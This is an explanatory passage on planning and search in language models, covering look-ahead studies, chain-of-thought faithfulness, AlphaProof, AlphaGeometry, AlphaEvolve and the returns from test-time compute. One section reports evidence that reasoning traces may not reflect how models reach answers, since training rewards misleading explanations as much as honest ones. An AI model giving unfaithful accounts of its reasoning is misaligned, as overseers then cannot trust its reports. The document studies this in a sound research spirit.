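| Fine-tuned models, tested on longer roads than in training | up to 8 |

Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could handle those longer roads. The models could therefore carry out longer plans than they could discover in training. Xu and colleagues use this to explain two results that seem to conflict. Bachmann and Nagarajan reported a failure, while Saparov and colleagues got small transformers to look at least 15 steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues mixed easy and hard maps in training, so a network could learn a short plan first and then extend it.

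When the models could write out the route from the destination back to the square before answering, they solved maps with 20 steps, the most that Xu and colleagues tried, after only 20 training updates. This shows that much of the difficulty comes from making the model answer at once, although the models learned the method from written examples and might not have discovered it on their own.

Developers can also change the training objective. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) examines why models learn these maps better when trained to predict several future tokens in parallel, and notes that the task is easier when starting from the end node. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a model reliably solved the task after training with an objective that does not depend on left-to-right order. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), Noci, Bachmann and colleagues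 had a model feed its internal vectors back into itself for several steps before choosing a token, and trained those steps to match the tokens that followed. The model did substantially better than ordinary models on mazes and Sudoku. With all three methods, models still learn to match existing sequences and receive no reward for success.

### Looking ahead within a single step

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure affects fiction, where an author often has to decide on a character's past before writing the conflict it will resolve. They conjecture that models trained on finished novels learn to write contrived endings instead, but concede that this is hard to test. Researchers have looked for planning in cases where the later goal is easier to identify, such as chess moves and rhymes.

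*What's the plan?* (2026) calls planning explicit if the plan is part of the model's output, as in a chain of thought, and implicit if it exists only in the network's internal activity. To look for implicit planning, researchers often use activation patching. They run the network on two similar inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. If it does, the network was using information stored in that part.

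*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applied this to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, without its tree search. The network has 109 million parameters and treats each square of the board like a token. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't, because such positions are hard to judge without looking ahead.

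In each puzzle, they disturbed the network's activity on the square where the player's second move, after the opponent's reply, would land. In the tenth layer, this lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the second move back to that of the first. Cutting this connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A simple classifier predicted the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

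This is strong evidence that a network can learn to look ahead within a single pass, though Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela does so in every position. Their results were weaker on puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned priors can override the look-ahead. Leela learned from games played with tree search, so none of this shows that predicting text leads to the same ability.

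Rhyme can be used to test whether a language model plans ahead. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the model might end the second with "night", and it could choose that word before writing the line or only on reaching the end. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues that found evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has the rhyme ready at the line break, before it writes the second line.

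Ma and Rui looked for the same behaviour in three families of open models. In the largest model of each, a classifier could predict the coming rhyme much better from the activity at the line break than just after it. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost nothing changed. These models switched only when Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the word "fright", which suggests that they refer back to that word when they produce the rhyme.

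The classifier's success at the line break was misleading for two of the three models, because a network can store information without using it. The 63% is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of prompts, and its confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. In ordinary prose, the same kind of classifier was no better than word frequencies at predicting a token eight places ahead.

*What's the plan?* nevertheless reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To count as planning there, the words in the middle of the line must help to reach the rhyme, which is possible even if the model keeps fetching the rhyme from the first line. The two studies therefore differ more over where in the text models keep information about the rhyme than over whether they prepare for it.

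Next-token training plausibly encourages this kind of anticipation. Poets choose the middle of a line with its end in mind, so a model that anticipates the end will predict the middle better. On the map of five roads, however, the lookup leaves the model little to gain from anticipating the destination.

### Is a chain of thought a search?

A chain of thought is a search if the model tries out alternatives and judges which to pursue. R1-Zero's restarts are searches in this sense, and so are the game trees that Schultz and colleagues taught their network to write. The 20-step chains in Xu and colleagues' experiment are planning without search, because they trace a path backward from its end. A model working through a long multiplication is neither searching nor planning.

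When a model searches in its chain of thought, the search isn't guaranteed to be systematic. A search algorithm is complete if it always finds a solution when one exists. An ordinary program achieves this by keeping an exact list of what it has tried. A language model has only its text to keep track of its attempts, so it may repeat a failed one or overlook an option.

*How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 100 Game24 puzzles. The language model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model.

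| Method | Puzzles solved | Search steps |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 17% | 1 |
| Most common of several answers | 23% | 10 |
| Best-of-N | 27% | 20 |
| Beam search with the language model | 35% | 124 |
| Depth-first search by an ordinary program | 100% | 1,623 |
| Breadth-first search that skips repeated states | 100% | 1,306 |

The beam search took less than a tenth as many steps as the depth-first search but missed almost two thirds of the solutions. It considered only the few next moves the model suggested, and sometimes the right one wasn't among them. The step counts also understate the beam search's computation, because each of its steps runs a language model with billions of parameters many times, while each step of the depth-first search takes only a little arithmetic.

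Lin and colleagues then had the program list all possible moves when necessary and used the language model to judge and rank them. This solved nearly every puzzle and reduced the number of states visited by up to 99.1% compared with brute force. In a stricter version, the program tries the model's suggestions first and keeps the rest of the moves in reserve, which makes the search complete.

They also asked models to search by themselves and found that both ordinary language models and reasoning models searched inefficiently, needing many samples to get satisfactory results. The models did better when the prompt described a systematic strategy. This suggests that they could carry out parts of a search but did not organise it well on their own. The study dates from February 2025, when reasoning models were new, so it is weak evidence of how well current ones search.

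In Game24 any solution will do. Planning a delivery route is different, because almost every route is possible and the difficulty lies in finding a short one. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, study tasks of this kind, in which a program can check any move and score any finished solution, and the number of possible solutions can grow without limit. They prove that the chance of finding the best one is at most

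$$\frac{I + \log 2}{\log N}$$

where $N$ is the effective number of candidates for the best solution and $I$ is the information about it that the search has gathered so far.

A round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 possible routes, and one through 20 cities has about 61 quadrillion. If each route is equally likely to be the shortest, a 50% chance of finding it takes at least 7.7 bits of information for 10 cities and 26.9 bits for 20. Going from 10 to 20 cities therefore multiplies the number of routes by more than 300 billion, but the information needed by only about 3.5. A model can handle an enormous search space if its steps keep ruling out large parts of it, but it needs far more steps if each one reveals little.

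The theorem sets a limit for any reasoner and does not measure how well language models search. But Astorga and colleagues report that language models waste steps by proposing moves that break the rules, even when the prompt states those rules, and by proposing the same move again in different words. For training, the researchers therefore built a search in which a program removes invalid moves and merges duplicates. One of their two methods for improving a model's step-by-step decisions is to fine-tune it on the best solutions this search finds.

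### What the written steps contribute

All of this assumes that the text of a chain of thought reflects how the model reaches its answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, thinks researchers are wrong to take this for granted. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes experiments by his group and others that support his view.

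In 2025, Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. They also found that a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and still solved the problem. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. In another 2025 study, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had hardly any effect on their answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half the steps barely lowered performance.

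Kambhampati argues that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, something between pattern matching and reasoning. In his view, the intermediate tokens make a useful continuation more likely, much as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory, and it barely matters what the words are. He adds that describing the reasoning step by step should be much harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

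The opposite happened on Xu and colleagues' maps, where models quickly learned to write out 20 steps but none got beyond eight without writing. Retrieval does not easily explain this either, because the maps were new and the answer depended on following the right road. Kambhampati's argument may still apply to problems that resemble many solved examples in the training data, where a model can often guess well.

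The dots are also less damaging than they seem. A fixed row of dots is the same for every problem, so a transformer can process all of it in parallel. The network can then do more calculations side by side, but it can't do a longer chain of calculations that each depend on the one before. In the five-cups problem, each token has to record something about the current arrangement. That record doesn't have to be readable English. William Merrill, who worked on both the dots and the theorems about chains of thought, told Quanta Magazine that nothing guarantees the text is meaningful.

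The deleted steps are harder to interpret. If 30% to 60% of them hardly matter, the other 40% to 70% matter more. Many of the steps that hardly matter may be what one would expect in a search, because a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, as does an attempt that the model later abandons. But a model might also write such steps merely because they resemble its training data. To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers would have to change what a check finds and see whether the model acts on it.

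Training gives no strong reason to expect faithful reasoning traces. Under R1's accuracy reward, a misleading explanation received the same reward as an honest one. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic and was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, thinks reinforcement learning is unlikely to make models write faithful traces.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects much of this criticism. He says OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and that it used its chain of thought, without a proof checker, to produce its proof on the unit distance problem, an open question in mathematics. He also dismisses an earlier Apple study, which found that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. He attributes the collapse to a training quirk in older models and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem.

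Bubeck has a point about the age of the evidence, and the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accept that findings on small open models may not apply to the newest ones. But a correct proof does not show which parts of the trace produced it. Bubeck also invites people to read the chain of thought behind the proof, although OpenAI released only a summary, which two experts rewrote with another model's help. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces, so outside researchers can't test the systems Bubeck is defending by repeating the experiments that swapped or deleted steps.

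## What have language models joined to a search and a verifier achieved?

In mathematics and programming, a computer can judge an attempt by checking the proof or running the program, much as the rules of Go determine who won. The best-documented systems that rely on such checks are Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, for competition mathematics, and AlphaEvolve, for algorithms. In all three, a language model proposes steps, a verifier checks them, and a search selects which to pursue.

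### AlphaProof

AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A person writing a proof in Lean usually enters short commands called tactics, and after each one Lean displays the known facts and the remaining goals. For example, a proof that there is always a prime larger than $n$ might begin with a tactic that gives the name $p$ to the smallest prime factor of $n! + 1$. Lean's core program accepts the finished proof only if every step is valid.

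Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat proving a theorem in Lean as a one-player game, with tactics as moves. After each move, Lean computes the new state exactly. The search merges states that are identical apart from names and the order of the facts, which avoids many of the duplicates that hamper a tree search over ordinary text.

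A transformer with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs. The search uses a version of AlphaGo's selection rule. If the estimate is $T$ tactics, the value in that rule is

$$Q = \gamma^{T-1}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal one tactic away from a proof scores 1, and a goal eight tactics away scores 0.48.

There is no complete list of possible tactics, so the network samples a few at each state. If the search keeps returning to a state, the network samples more there in case the first batch missed a good one. A tactic may also split a goal into several subgoals, and the proof then needs all of them. If one subgoal needs three more tactics and another needs eight, the search counts the goal as eight tactics away, not eleven. It favours the subgoal that looks hardest, since proving an easy one is wasted effort if the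 hard one is impossible.

AlphaProof's network is first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then learns to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. For reinforcement learning, it needs many different statements to prove, whereas every game of Go can start from the same empty board. A version of Google's Gemini therefore translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations are wrong; on a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right. But a wrong translation is usually still a definite mathematical statement, so AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it and learn from the result.

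Of its own attempts, AlphaProof learns only from those that end in a proof or a disproof. It also learns from some human proofs. Its policy learns to predict the successful tactics, whereas AlphaGo Zero's learned to match the search's visit counts. Predicting tactics is closer to ordinary next-token prediction, but most of the text AlphaProof learns from at this stage is its own verified proofs.

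### Longer searches and extra training

Hubert and colleagues tested the trained system with different amounts of computation, measured in TPU time. One TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. The Olympiad set contains 258 past problems, excluding geometry, and the Putnam set contains 189 problems from a competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
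|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved another 10.5% of the Olympiad problems when it searched for 12 hours instead of two minutes. Two minutes was enough for most of the problems it could solve in 12 hours.

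During training, the network learned much of what earlier searches had found, as happened in Go. The final network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, which earlier versions could not do even with far more search. These tests don't completely isolate the network's contribution, because even the two-minute runs include a search.

The results in the last two rows of the table come from a method that AlphaGo did not have. Gemini writes variants of the problem that AlphaProof is trying to solve, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. After several rounds of rewriting, each problem has hundreds of thousands of variants. AlphaProof then repeats its reinforcement learning on the variants and the original until it proves the original or runs out of time.

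Wei and colleagues contrast search, which guides a single answer, with reinforcement learning, which changes the model permanently. AlphaProof's extra training falls between the two because it changes the model's parameters to solve a single problem.

Hubert and colleagues argue that this training often solves problems that a larger tree search could not. Their results are consistent with this but do not prove it. Increasing the computation 1,000-fold, from 12 TPU hours to 500 TPU days, added 14.6 percentage points on the Olympiad set. That is about 1.5 points per doubling, compared with about 1.2 for the longer tree search. To show that the training made the difference, they would have to compare it with a tree search that also ran for 500 TPU days.

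### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a competition for school students with six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned full marks on four problems, for a total of 28 points. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), this was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem.

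The systems competed under different conditions from the students, who had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof needed two to three days of extra training for each of the three problems it solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Experts translated all the problems by hand. In a side experiment, the automatic translator also successfully translated the three that AlphaProof solved.

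Besides problem variants, Gemini contributed candidate answers. A problem that begins "Find all functions" requires an answer before anyone can prove it correct, so Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 answers to each problem of this kind. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each answer. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% of those to another, but only 7% of those to the hardest. The correct answers were among those the general language model proposed, and the search and Lean established which they were.

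Both of the unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. On the larger set of past problems, AlphaProof with extra training solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% of those in number theory. The formal language may be part of the difficulty. Experts needed more than a day to write one of the two unsolved problems in Lean, and the automatic translator did worse on combinatorics than on algebra or number theory.

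### AlphaGeometry

Lean's library lacked much of the geometry that Olympiad problems need, so DeepMind used a separate system, AlphaGeometry, for geometry problems. Its symbolic engine is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules to a diagram until it can deduce nothing more. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the engine can't add new points to the diagram, which hard proofs often need. A language model suggests a point, the engine deduces all it can from it, and the two steps repeat until the engine reaches the conclusion. In the 2024 problem, the useful point was $E$, placed on a given line so that angle $AEB$ was a right angle, which created several pairs of similar triangles.

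In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaGeometry2 on 50 formal problems based on the Olympiads from 2000 to 2024. Their results separate the contributions of the engine and the language model unusually well. The second and third rows include both the engine's 16 solutions and those that the language model made possible.

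| Configuration | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone | 16 |
| Engine and the model's most likely suggestion | 18 |
| Engine and 32 sampled suggestions | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 with its predecessor's set-up | 38 |
| Full system | 42 |

The model's single best guess solved only two more problems than the engine alone. Sampling 32 suggestions solved another seven, and the tree search accounts for most of the rest. The search contributed much more here than in AlphaProof's tests, although the two sets of tests differ too much to compare precisely. The full system runs several kinds of search tree with different language models, and the trees share the facts the engine has proved. With a single tree, the best results came from keeping 128 candidates at each of four levels, and enlarging the tree further solved no more problems.

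The engine contributed to the first AlphaGeometry's results, along with the language model. The full system solved 25 of a smaller set of 30 problems, and the engine alone solved 14. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, added an algebraic technique from the 1970s and 1980s to the engine and solved 21 without a language model. The language model still helped, since AlphaGeometry and the algebraic technique together solved 27.

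Adding a trained value function to TongGeometry, a rival system, improved its results only slightly, from 28 of the same 30 problems to all 30. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) still calls the value function instrumental, because the two additional problems were the hardest in the set.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which DeepMind researchers published in a paper dated 2024, uses evolutionary search to find programs instead of proofs. A language model rewrites a short piece of code, an evaluator runs and scores the result, and the highest-scoring versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. *The Little Scientist* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve can evolve entire codebases in several programming languages and pursue more than one objective. AlphaEvolve also keeps separate populations of programs so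 that one early success does not take over the whole search.

The best-known result concerns matrices, which are tables of numbers that computers multiply constantly. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that, applied twice, reduces this to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

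The reduction grows with matrix size, because one can divide a large matrix into 4 × 4 blocks and apply the method again inside each block. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the new method needs about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. The number of steps grows roughly as $N^{2.792}$ instead of $N^{2.807}$, where $N$ is the number of rows. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and improved on it for 14.

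The language model reached the 48 multiplications indirectly, by improving a program that looks for such methods by numerical optimisation. It changed how the program starts, measures error and adjusts its guesses. Google DeepMind (2025) says these changes took 15 mutations. AlphaEvolve therefore searches for a better search program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) points out that calls to a language model take a lot of compute, but once the model has written a good search program, that program can examine huge numbers of candidates with little compute.

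All of this depends on an automatic score, which the user normally has to provide. *AlphaEvolve* and its successors work well on problems where the goal is to find an object with some measurable property. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), for example, uses a similar method to look for tables of 0s and 1s that contain as many 1s as possible while avoiding certain patterns. A program can count the 1s and check for the patterns exactly. But failing to find a table with one more 1 doesn't prove that none exists. Checking a proof that such a table is impossible requires a different kind of verifier, such as Lean.

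AlphaEvolve also leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. By the four tests, it changes the computation at answer time and, with a good evaluator, the range of problems the system can solve. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result for about three quarters and improved on it for about a fifth. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that algorithms the system optimised now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

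### Gold without a formal proof search

At the 2025 Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level while reasoning in ordinary language, without a formal proof search. In tests that Chervonyi and colleagues had published only that February, OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of the 50 geometry problems. The Nature paper on AlphaProof, published in November 2025, still says that the Olympiad had been out of reach for language models, but the summer's results had already made that claim out of date.

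The lead on other benchmarks changed in similar ways. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle requires the solver to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. On 3 February 2026 Johan Land's search system led with 72.9%, and days later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think passed it with 84.6%. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics, Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% in May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September on a corrected set of problems. The corrections mean the two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, but they are unlikely to explain such a large difference on their own.

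Better models have partly replaced search in competition mathematics, where reaching gold level no longer requires building a tree of Lean tactics. But the benchmark results don't isolate the effect of search, because they compare whole systems that also differ in their underlying models, training and computation. Land's search may still have improved his system's results, even though a better system took the lead.

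A second reading is that models have learned in training what they would otherwise have to search for. AlphaProof shows that this can happen, because its later networks needed far fewer simulations to solve the same problems. A general model could learn from searches in the same way. But DeepSeek trained R1 without tree search, and R1 is still good at competition mathematics, so that skill is not evidence that a model's training included search.

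The search may also now run inside the product. Google has said that Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel and combines them. If the system also judges which solutions to pursue, it is searching by the definition used here, although the customer sees only one answer. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published enough about its strongest systems to show how many attempts they make, how they choose among them or what part search played in training. The public evidence shows that a formal proof search isn't necessary at Olympiad level, but it isn't enough to determine whether these systems search while answering, learned from search during training or simply reason better.

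An external verifier is still useful. AlphaEvolve's evaluator measures how well a new program works, which even a very good model may be unable to predict. Lean can find a mistake in a proof that the model had labeled correct. This matters more on open problems, where there is no known answer to compare with.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claims a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is an important open question in theoretical computer science, and a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis.

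According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI says that most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, or the equivalent. A few did not follow the procedure, including the work related to the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper was a single agent's response to a single prompt.

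If so, this would be the strongest evidence yet that a model can do research mathematics without an elaborate search around it. But the average covers only the results OpenAI selected. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, roughly eleven for every family it published. If the others took as long, the whole evaluation used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published family. A "single agent" may also sample and compare many attempts internally. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the computing time for individual problems. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

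The proofs can be checked without access to the model, and checking began at once. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. That left 719 manuscripts. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings. So as of October 2026, most of the main results had neither a formal proof nor an independent review.

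Reviewing the proofs may take a long time. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Lean can check a proof that no human can follow, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. AlphaProof's translator mistranslated two in five Olympiad problems, and research problems are often harder to state formally.

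Lean also does not check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, corrected him. "Open" on the list meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

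## How much does extra computation at answer time buy, and at what price?

Test-time compute is the computation a system uses to produce an answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. In his lecture, OpenAI's Noam Brown calls it "a new dimension for scaling". Training budgets had grown rapidly, but an answer from ChatGPT without reasoning still cost less than a cent. Scaling test-time compute was new for chatbots, but game programs had already done it, and an early measurement of its value came from a board game.

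### An exchange rate from Hex

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play the connection game Hex. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. A program called MoHex plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could rate each network by its distance from perfect play.

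The networks trained with a tree search of 64 positions per move. Jones then tested some of them on the 9 × 9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. For the same playing strength, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much test-time compute. If $T$ is the training compute and $S$ the test-time compute, players of equal strength lie on a curve

$$S \propto T^{-1.18}$$

because $10^{1.18}$ is about 15. The trade stops when the search is down to a single position. At the other end, each network's rating follows an S-shaped curve as the search grows, so a weak network gains less and less from searching more.

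Jones had expected a player to need much less compute at test time than in training. He suggests that each can replace the other so easily because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position the network might meet.

Whether extra training or extra search uses less compute overall depends on how much people use the program, since training happens once and search happens at every move. At Jones's rate, multiplying training compute by ten adds nine times the original amount and saves 14/15 of the search compute. This reduces the total only if search over the program's lifetime would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times the original training compute.

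### Accuracy against the logarithm of compute

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME, one plotted against reinforcement learning compute and the other against test-time compute. The compute axes had no numbers, but the philosopher Toby Ord infers in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each logarithmic axis covers a factor of about 100. On his reading, 100 times more test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 9 percentage points per doubling, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

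Both charts show roughly straight lines, so each gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. A mixture of easy and hard problems is enough to produce such a line. Suppose a benchmark has four problems, which a model solves in 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of its attempts. The average chance of solving a problem at least once is then 19% with 10 attempts, 43% with 100, 68% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about one solved problem on average, until all four are solved.

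Similar curves predate reasoning models. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, quotes results for AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind. AlphaCode solved almost no problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues that METR also quotes, found that the share of problems solved at least once often grew in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of samples, across four orders of magnitude.

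Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for a counterpart to Jones's exchange rate in published benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, close to Jones's 15. However, Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.

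The agreement with Hex is partly luck. Models with more training compute are usually larger and use more computation for each token, so the ratio would be smaller if it counted computation instead of tokens. The comparison also averages over different models in each group. Villalobos and Atkinson, whom Ruiloba Portilla cites, estimated earlier that cutting training computation by a factor of 10 requires 10 to 100 times as much computation at answer time.

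### The 2026 curves

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured such curves under controlled conditions in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right.

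| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
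| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, calculated from the others, changes how to interpret the TerminalBench result. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit, and the gain looks negligible only because the new limit was close to the usual one. HealthBench scores barely changed with 625 times more tokens. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

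These scores are also somewhat generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A larger budget helps much more in computer security. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures performance by a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million.

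AISI's explanation resembles the four-problem example. The minimum number of tokens any model needed to solve a task grew roughly in proportion to the time a human needs. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

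Newer models also gain more from a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably, while they saved tokens less consistently. More tokens do not make up for a weak model. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested on The Last Ones, stopped improving well before the 100-million-token limit.

### Longer chains, more answers, more agents

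A developer can use extra tokens for one long chain of thought, many separate answers, or several agents that share the work. Ord attributes most of the initial gain from reasoning models to longer chains, in which a model can go back and correct a mistake. In his example, reinforcement learning improved the model somewhat at a fixed length, but it also enabled the model to benefit from chains about 30 times longer, and the extra length contributed much more.

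A chain stops being useful when the model stops producing new answers. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, 92% to 100% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, not because it had run out of tokens. Telling the model that an answer was wrong helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback prompts a model to keep looking even when it is confident in a wrong answer.

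Generating several separate answers to the same question helps when one attempt starts badly and another does not. The simplest way to combine them is to take the most common answer. Brown gives the example of Google's language model Minerva, whose score on MATH rose from 33.6% to 50.3% this way, but he notes that the gain levels off before 100 samples.

Voting levels off because more samples only identify the model's most common answer more reliably. If 40% of a model's answers to a question are right and 30% agree on the same mistake, the right answer wins a vote of 100 samples about 88% of the time, and almost always wins with 1,000. If the percentages are swapped, the wrong answer is almost certain to win with 1,000 samples. Voting can therefore reliably solve only problems where the model's most common answer is already right. It also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers,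 so it is hard to use for proofs, because two correct proofs seldom have the same wording.

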